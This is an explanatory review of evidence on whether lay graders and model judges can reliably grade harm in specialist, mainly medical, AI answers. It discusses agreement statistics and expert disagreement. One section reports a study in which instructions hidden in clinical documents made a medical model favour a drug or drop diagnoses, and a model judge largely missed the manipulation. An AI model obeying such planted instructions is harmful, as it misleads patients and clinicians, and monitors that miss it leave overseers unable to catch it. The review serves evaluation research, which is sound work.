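# Can non-experts or AI models reliably judge harm in specialist answers?

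## What is being judged, by whom, and how agreement is measured

Grading an AI system's answers for harm means deciding, for each answer, whether it could lead to someone getting hurt. Developers need these grades before they release a chatbot, and researchers and regulators need them afterwards. The stakes are clearest in medicine. In the United States alone, 43 million patients ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month, according to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025). The obvious choice is an expert grader, someone professionally qualified in the field of the question, but experts are scarce and expensive. Much of the work therefore goes to lay graders, often paid online workers with no training in the field, or to model judges, which are language models prompted or trained to rate another system's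 answers. Researchers then check these cheaper graders against a set of expert labels, called the reference standard.

A weak judge is a grader who knows less about the question than the system being graded. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check without help.

### One reply, three graders

Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot: "My baby is seven weeks old and has a temperature of 38.5°C. She's feeding a bit less than usual but seems fine. How do I bring the fever down?" The reply is warm and well organised. It recommends light clothing, a comfortable room and small, frequent feeds, and explains that fever is part of the body's response to infection and how to check for dehydration by counting wet nappies. Every sentence is true, but the reply doesn't say to take the baby to a doctor at once. A temperature above 38°C in an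 infant under three months calls for emergency medical attention. Draelos and colleagues gave their physician graders almost exactly this case as an example of an answer that is missing a critical fact.

A lay grader can fault the reply only if they know about the age threshold, or suspect there is one and look it up, and nothing in the text hints at it. A physician who treats children knows the rule, but also needs to see the parent's question, because the age appears only there. The grading form must also count omissions as defects, since a physician using a form that asks only about factual errors would correctly report none.

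The rule was very probably in a model judge's training text, but the judge has to recall it unprompted and then check the reply for it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well judges detect omissions in clinical notes that summarise a consultation. They paired each clean note with a version containing one planted flaw and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 equal to chance. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a deletion. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among judges did not produce usable detection. Having the judge first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note did help, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions,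 at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Those judges also had the consultation transcript, whereas in the case of the feverish baby there is no transcript and the missing rule appears nowhere in the judge's input.

### Preference, accuracy, quality and harm

Grading forms put different questions about the same reply, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

Preference is which of two replies a grader likes better. It is quick to collect, and developers use it both to rank models and to train them. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose between two replies without knowing which models had written them, and to score each reply for harmlessness and accuracy. Clinicians rated their chosen reply no more harmless than the rejected one in 46% of 5,168 comparisons, and no more accurate in 39%. Most of those cases were ties. Clinicians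 chose a reply they had rated strictly more harmful in only 4.0% of votes, so they did not tend to prefer harmful replies, but their votes carried little information about harm. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues class completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable, since the complete reply to the parent is the one that mentions the hospital.

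Lay people can like a reply for reasons that have even less to do with safety. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) reports a vignette experiment in which participants in urban India compared a chatbot that prescribed medication with one that declined to. The 54% majority for the chatbot that prescribed was not statistically significant, but participants described its replies as more credible, and one said how much it sounded like a doctor with "a big medicine name".

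Accuracy is whether the statements in a reply are true. The fever reply is fully accurate but could lead to a death, whereas a wrong date for the discovery of penicillin would harm no one. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, is designed to separate accuracy from harm. Graders score each claim from 1 to 5 for the damage that would follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, whether or not it is actually wrong. A drug dose scores high, while background about how a study was run scores 1 or 2.

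Overall quality, usually a single grade from 1 to 5, combines all of this with tone and organisation, so a reply that omits a referral can still score well if the rest is excellent. Some review forms rate these qualities separately. *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024) used separate items for completeness, freedom from error, the extent of possible harm and the likelihood of harm. Even with separate labels, a harmful omission may not be counted as unsafe. Draelos and colleagues defined "unsafe" as an element of the response that could harm a patient who acted on it, and had a different label for missing information. By those definitions, the fever reply belongs under missing information and perhaps not under "unsafe". Their physicians found 5% to 13% of replies unsafe, depending on the chatbot, and 21.6% to 43.2% problematic in some way. A potentially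 fatal omission may be included only in the second figure, which also covers replies whose only fault was bad writing.

### What counts as harm

Harm to a person who relies on an answer has two components, severity (how bad the outcome would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). Most feverish babies recover whatever their parents do, but a minority have a bacterial infection that can kill them. The fever reply therefore combines a modest likelihood with the worst possible severity, and a single score would hide that. Physicians often rate severity using the World Health Organization's five classes, which run from no harm to death. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reproduces the WHO wording for "severe", which covers outcomes that require life-saving or other major intervention, shorten life expectancy or leave major lasting damage.

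The likelihood of harm depends on who is asking. The same fever reply would be reasonable for a healthy four-year-old. In the scoring scheme from *Safe for Whom?* (2025), graders rate likelihood from 1 to 7 for a specific user, given that user's circumstances, and rate severity on a scale that does not vary with the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied this kind of scoring to 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model judge scored the replies twice, once with only the recent exchange and once with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. With the profile, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations rated safe without it were rated unsafe for that person. For example, advice to fast is harmless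 to most adults but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Because a model produced the scores and one author read a sample of the high-risk cases, the results are better evidence that context changes the verdict than of how many replies are dangerous.

A harm of commission is damage that would result from following the answer's advice, while a harm of omission would result from the answer leaving out something necessary. One added sentence can turn an omission into a commission as well. For example, if the fever reply also advised calling a doctor after three days, a parent who waited that long would be following its advice.

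Omissions are a bigger problem than inappropriate recommendations, at least in advice to doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. Board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm. Recommending an inappropriate action counted as an error of commission, and leaving out an appropriate one as an error of omission. The AI systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The study also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, which shows that an answer can be unsafe even if it contains nothing dangerous.

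The harms discussed so far fall on someone who relies on a wrong or incomplete answer, or on a child or patient in that person's care. An answer can also endanger other people, and then accuracy and completeness make it more dangerous, as with instructions for making a poison. The grader then has to judge how much the answer would help a malicious person do damage, rather than whether the advice is right for the person who asked, and a good clinician may not be qualified to judge that. Draelos and colleagues call requests such as help with forging a medical licence "a different dimension of safety" and leave them out of their test. If a single "harmfulness" score covers both kinds of answer, accuracy and completeness improve the score for one kind and worsen it for the other.

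### Measuring agreement

There are several ways to measure how closely two graders agree on the same answers, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model judges and found that the usual measure depends on the type of judgement. The studies usually used kappa or the intraclass correlation for categories and ordered ratings, ordinary correlation for continuous scores, and classification metrics such as sensitivity for yes-or-no labels.

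Suppose physicians label 50 of 1,000 answers harmful. The prevalence, the share of answers that are harmful by the reference standard, is 5%. A model judge flags 50 answers, 20 of them correctly. It has missed 30 harmful answers, raised 30 false alarms and correctly passed 920 harmless answers.

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two labels match, here (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 94%. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader flags, here 20 / 50, or 40%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that the grader leaves unflagged, here 920 / 950, or about 97%. The grader missed 30 of the 50 harmful answers, so the 94% agreement makes it look more fit for use than it is.

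Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. In the most common version, Cohen's kappa, chance means that each grader keeps the same overall rate of flagging but scatters the flags at random. Here both sides flag 5%, so they would coincide on 0.05 × 0.05 of the answers as harmful and on 0.95 × 0.95 as harmless, which makes pₑ = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest reading the figure through disagreement. The judge and the physicians differ on 6% of answers where chance would make them differ on 9.5%, so the judge has removed only a little over a third of the disagreement expected from random flagging.

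Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight, so the rare "harmful" class counts as much as the common "harmless" one. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of answers that both graders put in it, divided by the sum of the two graders' totals for it. This is 40 / 100, or 0.40, for "harmful" and 1,840 / 1,900, or 0.97, for "harmless". Their average, the macro-F1, is 0.68. Researchers often report macro-F1 for rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria that a grader sorts into two classes, "met" and "not met".

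The table compares this judge with two others on the same 1,000 answers. One never flags anything, and the other is cautious and has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Judge in the example | Judge that never flags | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 50 | 0 | 140 |
| Harmful answers caught, of 50 | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| False alarms | 30 | 0 | 95 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 95% | 90% |
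| Sensitivity | 40% | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless judge highest and the judge that catches nearly every harmful answer lowest. Kappa and macro-F1 rank the judges correctly, but the judge that catches 45 harmful answers scores only a few hundredths higher than the one that catches 20. Only sensitivity shows this difference clearly, and it needs to be reported with specificity because a judge that flagged every answer would have 100% sensitivity.

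Kappa also depends on how common harm is. If half of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the cautious judge would have a kappa of 0.80 instead of 0.43, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless harm was about equally common in both. Estimates are also less precise when harm is rare. With only 50 harmful answers, a measured sensitivity of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 28% to 54%.

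In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) planted hidden instructions in clinical documents and images, for example to favour a particular drug, and tested whether a model judge could spot the manipulation. The judge read either the medical model's answer or its "verbalized thoughts", a plain-language rendering of the model's internal state. To check the judge's reading of the answers, two physicians scored 234 of them using the same scoring instructions as the judge. They agreed with the judge on 81.6% and 82.1% of the answers, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.36 and 0.26.

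Low prevalence, about 11% positives, explains only part of the low kappas, though Hauke and colleagues attribute them to it rather than to genuine disagreement. Working back through the formula, chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 71% and 76%, which left the judge little room to improve on chance. But the physicians rated the same 234 answers and reached a kappa of 0.78 with each other. They differed from one another on about 15 answers and from the judge on 43 and 42. Much of the gap came from covert drug recommendations in the image cases, which the physicians flagged more often than the judge did. The disagreement was therefore real, and mostly came from the judge missing manipulation that the physicians flagged. Because the target was manipulation rather than harm as such, the figures do not show how well the judge would detect dangerous advice.

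Ratings on a scale need measures that distinguish small disagreements from large ones. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement in proportion to its size, so "mild" against "moderate" counts less than "none" against "death". The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the variance of interest divided by the total variance (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). For harm ratings, that is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from differences between graders or random error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies about mental health. The ICCs were between 0.087 and 0.295, so most of the variation in scores did not come from differences between the replies.

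The ICC has a consistency version, which ignores a constant difference between raters, and an absolute-agreement version, which counts it. A model judge that rates every answer exactly one point milder than the physicians do has perfect consistency. Only the absolute-agreement version reflects its leniency, a tendency to pass answers that the reference standard fails.

### Agreement is not correctness

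All these measures compare labels with other labels, so they show whether graders agree (reliability) but not whether they are right (validity). Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Four of them call between six and nine recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls twelve abnormal. Dropping the fifth raises the average agreement between pairs from 73% to 88%. These figures aren't enough to tell whether the fifth obstetrician is overcautious or is the only one who notices the babies in distress.

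Graders can also agree because they miss the same problem. In one of the attacks that Hauke and colleagues tested, an instruction hidden in every patient's discharge letter made the model summarise the letter in reassuring phrases and leave out the diagnoses. Reading the summaries without the letters, the judge flagged 2 of 50 in one version of the attack and 1 of 50 in the other, and the physicians flagged almost none, so agreement was close to perfect.

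*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) documents a subtler case, in which the shared blind spot came from the rubric. The benchmark scores commission harm from 0 to 3 and omission harm from 0 to 4. On 100 replies, the model judge's omission scores agreed with those of two physicians at weighted kappas of 0.571 and 0.745, while the physicians agreed with each other at 0.578. By this measure, the judge did as well as a physician. But the rubric capped the omission score at 1 for any refusal that refers the user to usable help. In one scenario, a patient asks how to taper alprazolam, with ten days' supply left, no prescriber for six weeks and a risk of seizures from stopping abruptly. The model under test gave warnings and a list of places to seek a prescription, but no tapering schedule.

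Gringras had a second model apply a more detailed protocol, which scored all five such replies at 2. Across the benchmark, the detailed protocol found some omission harm in 551 replies, and the judge gave 477 of them an omission score of zero. Kappa between the judge and the detailed protocol was 0.014. The detailed protocol isn't a reference standard either, because the model applying it graded some of its own replies, and doctors could reasonably disagree about giving a patient a schedule for tapering alone. But whether the judge or the detailed protocol was right, the physicians' agreement with the judge could not have exposed the problem, because they scored under the same rule as the judge. Gringras points out that a better judge would have the same problem.

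## How far medical experts agree with each other about harm

A reference standard is itself a set of human judgements. Someone has to choose the experts, the question they answer and the rule for combining their answers, and each choice affects how good a lay grader or model judge appears.

### How physicians built the NOHARM standard

To build the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which physicians had asked specialists for advice. Three physicians sampled these, picked 149 candidates and changed inessential facts to keep patients from being identified. Specialists then reviewed the cases and the recommended management. In 61% of cases, the review led to small changes in the recommendations or added missing details. A case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the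 recommendations. This rule left 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and removed some disagreement about the right advice before any rating began.

Eight language models then proposed possible actions for each case, both appropriate and inappropriate, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a stated dose. They produced 17,278 actions in all. A physician merged the duplicates with the help of two models, leaving 4,249. Because models wrote the list, a necessary action that none of them proposed would probably go unscored.

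Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, which produced 12,747 annotations. They used a 9-point scale, on which 7 to 9 means that the answer should recommend the action, 1 to 3 means that it should not, and 4 to 6 means that the matter is uncertain. The rating also determines how severe an error would be, with 7 or 3 meaning mild, 8 or 2 moderate, and 9 or 1 severe. In one case, a woman with metastatic melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wants to continue treatment. Raters might give "cancel the next infusion" a 9 and "go ahead with premedication" a 1. Leaving out the first would then be a severe error of omission, and recommending the second would be a severe error of commission.

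Wu and colleagues counted three ratings as concordant if they fell within a three-point range, and 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions met this rule. On 84%, all three raters gave the same rating or one differed by a single point. The 95.5% apparently leaves out actions in the uncertain middle of the scale, where disagreement is most likely. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though one rater expects mild harm from omitting the action and another expects severe harm. The figure is therefore good evidence that specialists agree on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agree on how much harm doing otherwise would cause.

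Wu and colleagues describe judgements of severe harm as "inherently noisy", and they counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. An error rated 9, 9 and 8 was counted as moderate, which reduced its weight in the overall score from 24 to 8. The benchmark's severe error rates are therefore cautious, since they exclude errors that only two of the three physicians considered severe.

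Most of the severe errors were omissions, especially among weaker models. Strict scoring may account for some of this, because the model that matched answers to the menu often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, and Wu and colleagues suggest that doctors and models may not treat spelling these out as part of the task.

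### Where physicians split on HealthBench

NOHARM's raters judged short, specific actions, whereas the physicians who rated replies for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, judged whether a whole chatbot reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of one reply and one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Since 77% of the labels were "met", chance alone would have produced disagreement on about 35%, so kappa is a little below 0.4. Most criteria do not directly concern harm, but disagreement was above average (25.8%) in the group concerned with emergency referrals.

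Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the labels into three parts. Physician identity accounts for 2.4%, because some physicians are stricter overall than others. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. Neither factor accounts for the remaining 81.8%.

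Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the disagreement when they interpret this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement. Their model has no term for the individual reply, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies. The rate at which two graders differ allows a rough correction. With yes-or-no labels, half that rate, or about 0.11, is the variance among graders of the same reply, and the total variance is 0.18. About 60% of the variation therefore comes from physicians disagreeing over the same reply. Very little of that comes from some physicians being consistently stricter or more lenient than others, so screening out harsh or generous graders would hardly help.

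Physicians disagree mostly about borderline replies. They must judge each criterion as met or not met, but a reply can partly meet one. Suppose the reply about the feverish baby had ended with "contact your doctor if you're concerned". One physician might accept this as a referral and another might fail it for lacking urgency, even though both notice the same weakness. In the HealthBench data, disagreement was 1.9% where nearly all the verdicts were passes and 38.5% where fewer than half were passes.

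This pattern comes partly from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the physicians' own pass rate, and when that rate is near 100%, there can be little disagreement. When they left a case's own labels out of the measure, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The evidence is also weaker for bad replies, which matter most for harm, because disagreement was still high in the lowest-quality group.

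Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty involved. Physicians grading the replies disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% where the question involved no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. The odds of disagreement (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were 2.55 times as high for ambiguous or incomplete questions as for questions with no uncertainty. For questions where the medicine was uncertain, the odds were practically the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01).

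Physicians may make different assumptions about missing information. If the parent hadn't given the baby's age, one grader might picture a newborn and another a toddler, and they would judge the same advice in opposite ways. When the evidence is unsettled, physicians can still agree that a good reply should admit it. This suggests that more complete questions would reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because the uncertainty tags explained only 3.4% of the variation. Questions with missing information may also have come with criteria that are harder to apply.

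Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. About 94% of cases had only two graders, so a dispute was usually one vote against one. Some of the disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own grading, but this can't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

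### Studies with very low agreement

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed little in their ratings, with intraclass correlations below 0.3. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, where guidelines are less prescriptive. The differences were consistent, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to cultural context. Adding more raters wouldn't settle this kind of dispute. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 for being directive and another gives it 5 for the same reason, the average of 3 matches neither opinion.

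Some very low agreement figures are less alarming than they look. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians rate chatbot answers to 15 common questions about emergency care. The intraclass correlations were between −0.18 and 0.05, which is no better than chance. But the clinicians rated completeness, empathy, clarity and length rather than harm, and they rated all three chatbots' answers to a question together. An intraclass correlation also falls towards zero when the things rated are all about equally good, even if the raters broadly agree, and here between 65% and 79% of the ratings were favourable, depending on the quality being rated.

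The amount of disagreement also depends on how fine the scale is. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) introduced a grading tool with ten domains, including accuracy, safety and completeness. Clinicians rate each domain on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Fifteen clinicians used it on 250 outputs, 50 of them written by physicians on Reddit. Pairs of clinicians chose the same option 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", pairs matched 59.3% to 79.6% of the time.

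Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement was about the strength of ratings rather than their direction. This is reasonable, although merging categories raises raw agreement even between people who answer at random. The figures also pool all ten domains, so they don't show how well clinicians agreed on safety alone. The instruction to imagine an expert's ideal answer before scoring may have caused some of the disagreement. Only three of the 15 clinicians were "very confident" that they could do this, and eight were "somewhat confident".

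Studies that report agreement on harm separately have had mixed results. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, which tested advice on bone stress injuries, found that reviewers generally agreed closely, but agreed least on harm. The paper's explanation is that harm depends on context and on each clinician's attitude to risk. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters agreed closely on the safety of 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease (kappa 0.854), but less closely on accuracy and empathy (intraclass correlations 0.647 and 0.552). Agreement on harm can therefore be high, at least for standard questions about a single disease.

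Even when two raters almost always agree, their agreement is weak evidence if nearly all answers get the same score. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports 98.2% exact agreement on the clinical risk of 110 answers about vascular surgery and perioperative care. But the weighted kappa was 0.491, with a confidence interval from about zero to 1, because too few answers were risky to test whether the raters would recognise the same ones.

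### One judge under different standards

When experts disagree, the rule for combining their labels into a standard can make the same judge look strict or lenient. Suppose three physicians label 1,000 answers. All three flag 20 answers as harmful, exactly two flag another 30, exactly one flags another 60, and nobody flags the other 890. A model judge flags 18 answers from each of the first three groups and 27 from the last. The row for a single physician shows the average across the three.

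| An answer counts as harmful if | Harmful answers | Caught by the judge | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three physicians flag it | 20 | 18 | 90% | 63 |
| At least two flag it | 50 | 36 | 72% | 45 |
| One chosen physician flags it | 60 | 36 | 60% | 45 |
| Any of the three flags it | 110 | 54 | 49% | 27 |

If harm counts only when every physician flags it, the judge seems to catch nearly all of it but to raise many false alarms. If one physician's flag is enough, the judge seems to miss half the harm. Requiring unanimity suits a study such as NOHARM, where the aim is to be sure the reported errors are real. A developer trying to find every possible danger before release would have reason to treat a single physician's flag as a warning.

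When a study relies on a single expert, the result depends on who that expert is. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and the study's author labelled the same 50 replies for whether they handled uncertainty appropriately. One of the clinicians agreed with the author at a kappa of 0.88 but with the other clinician at only 0.47. All four model judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, so how lenient the models appeared would depend on which clinician they were compared with.

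Adjudication adds another opinion when the first ones conflict. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians had a mean kappa of 0.61 on whether answers were correct, and one additional rating resolved 91.6% of 2,770 undecided labels. This produces a usable label but doesn't show that the outvoted physician was wrong. A judge that agreed with that physician is still marked as mistaken.

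The most generous way to score a judge is to count its answer as correct if it matches any one of the experts. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four medical experts and GPT-4 to choose the better of two summaries or call a tie. GPT-4 matched at least one expert on 83% of pairs. In their review of model judges in healthcare, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4's agreement with the majority of experts was only 51%.

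The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing at random would score about 60% or more. All four experts agreed on just 19.2% of pairs. On the rest, they gave at least two of the three possible answers, so a random choice would match one of them at least two-thirds of the time. Against a majority verdict, random choice would score about 33%, so the 51% is also modest. The experts were comparing the quality of summaries rather than judging harm, but the same arithmetic applies to any labels on which experts often differ.

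### Is matching the experts an easy bar?

Developers often call a judge "expert-level" if it agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other. This seems easy to achieve where physicians agree poorly, and several judges have done it. NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians at a mean weighted kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the combined scores of several models were closer to an expert panel's scores than a second human panel's scores were, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. HealthBench's model grader also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

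Matching the rate at which experts agree with each other can be an undemanding standard. Suppose two physicians each mislabel 10% of answers, independently of one another. They will agree on 82% of answers, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A judge that also makes independent errors on 10% of answers will agree with either physician 82% of the time, and so counts as expert-level. A flawless judge would score only 90%, because the physician is wrong on the rest. Disagreement among experts therefore lowers both the score needed to count as expert-level and the score a flawless judge would get. Using a panel raises the flawless judge's score to 97%, because the majority of three such physicians is right that often. If the physicians tend to make the same mistakes, however, a judge that shares those mistakes can score higher than a flawless one.

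For a fair comparison, a judge tested against a panel's majority should be compared with a single physician tested in the same way, with that physician's own vote excluded from the majority. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of AI-written hospital discharge summaries, comes close to this. It compared each of seven physicians with the majority of the other six, and its panel of model judges with the majority of all seven.

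NOHARM's kappa of 0.804 measures how well the model judge and the physicians agreed on whether an answer contained a listed action. Specialists had already decided how harmful it would be to leave that action out. The result supports using a model to apply an expert standard, but it is not evidence that the model could have set one.

The usual reply to the argument that expert disagreement sets an easy bar for judges is that experts disagree mainly about borderline answers. If so, low agreement between experts wouldn't excuse a judge for getting clear cases wrong, such as by missing an obvious danger. A study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite offers some support for this reply. Pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall but 48% for atypia, a borderline diagnosis. The HealthBench results and the high concordance on NOHARM's actions are also consistent with it.

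This argument is weaker for mental health. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can be fatal, and their disagreements came from different ideas of good care. If one psychiatrist considers an answer about suicide dangerous and another considers it appropriate, a study cannot safely set the case aside as minor.

Even where the reply holds, an average kappa cannot show whether a judge gets the clear cases right. A judge can match the physicians' average by doing well on borderline answers while missing some dangers that every physician would catch. Reporting results separately for answers on which the experts were unanimous would reveal these misses. In the example with three physicians, the judge did not flag two of the 20 answers that all three had flagged, and disagreement among the experts cannot explain those two misses.

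## What lay graders detect and what they miss

Cases on which the experts agree are a fair test of lay graders too. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on replies to people in distress, looking for a problem that is easy to mistake for kindness.

### Warmth taken for safety

Suppose a user writes that a friend has cancelled dinner for the third time and obviously doesn't care about them. Chi and colleagues would call a reply soothing if it comforts the user, reframing if it suggests that the friend may be overwhelmed at work, and endorsing if it agrees that the friend doesn't care. A reply endorses if it presents guesses about other people's motives as fact, sides with the user about who is to blame, or intensifies the emotion. Endorsement may entrench an interpretation that is making the user miserable, even while the tone stays calm and supportive.

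GPT-5.6 answered each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times: once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies in both roles as more soothing than the uninstructed ones. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, and the therapist did the opposite.

The human comparison used 90 of these replies, three for each of 30 posts. Two raters with clinical training, from a university counselling programme, independently scored 60 of them. Ninety-four American adults from an online panel each read one post with its three replies and filled in a lay version of the same form, so each reply received about three lay ratings. Graders first marked whether a behaviour was present and then rated its strength, which separates failing to notice endorsement from misjudging how strong it was.

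Both experts marked a form of endorsement as present 30 times. The lay majority found 18 of these, a sensitivity of 60%. Its specificity was 86%.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the lay majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity of the lay majority | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Reliability of a single lay grader (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average against expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
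| The two model judges against expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.65 |
| One expert against the other (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Lay graders often judged replies to be soothing when neither expert did, and often missed endorsement that both experts saw. Both errors are what one would expect from people who respond to a reply's general warmth.

Their overall ratings did not reveal the difference either. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay graders gave the friend 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist 2.78 and the uninstructed version 2.73. The gap between friend and therapist was well within the half-point margin that Chi and colleagues had set in advance as too small to matter. Lay graders identified the role behind a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing, but a developer who compared the versions by helpfulness alone could not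 have told that one of them endorsed more. The similar ratings are weaker evidence than the missed instances that lay graders overlook endorsement, because the friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation. Even graders who disliked endorsement might have given the two similar ratings.

The 60% comes from 30 instances, so the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The reference standard is also shaky, because the two experts agreed only weakly on endorsement (kappa 0.40, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Counting only the instances that both experts marked removes the open disputes, but with agreement this weak, some of their joint marks are probably coincidences. The scoring form may have contributed to the disagreement. For two of the three kinds of endorsement, the lowest strength that a grader can give to a behaviour marked "present"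 is described in a way that amounts to "absent", so graders could record the same judgement in two ways.

The study shows that untrained people, given a form that names the behaviour, still overlook a good deal of what trained people mark. It doesn't show that endorsement is harmful, because nobody measured what happened to the people who received such replies. Chi and colleagues also accept that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response.

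### Fluency and length taken for accuracy

Medical answers can be judged against a firmer standard than emotional support can. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer questions from the public. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their combined ratings put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

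In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers were drawn from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 accurate ones by GPT-3 and 30 inaccurate ones by GPT-3. Participants rated 95% of the accurate GPT-3 answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers as valid. If "not valid" counts as a flag, their specificity on the GPT-3 answers was 95% and their sensitivity was 13%. They also trusted the inaccurate answers slightly more than the doctors' (4.06 against 3.85 out of 5) and were about as willing to follow them, although neither difference was statistically significant.

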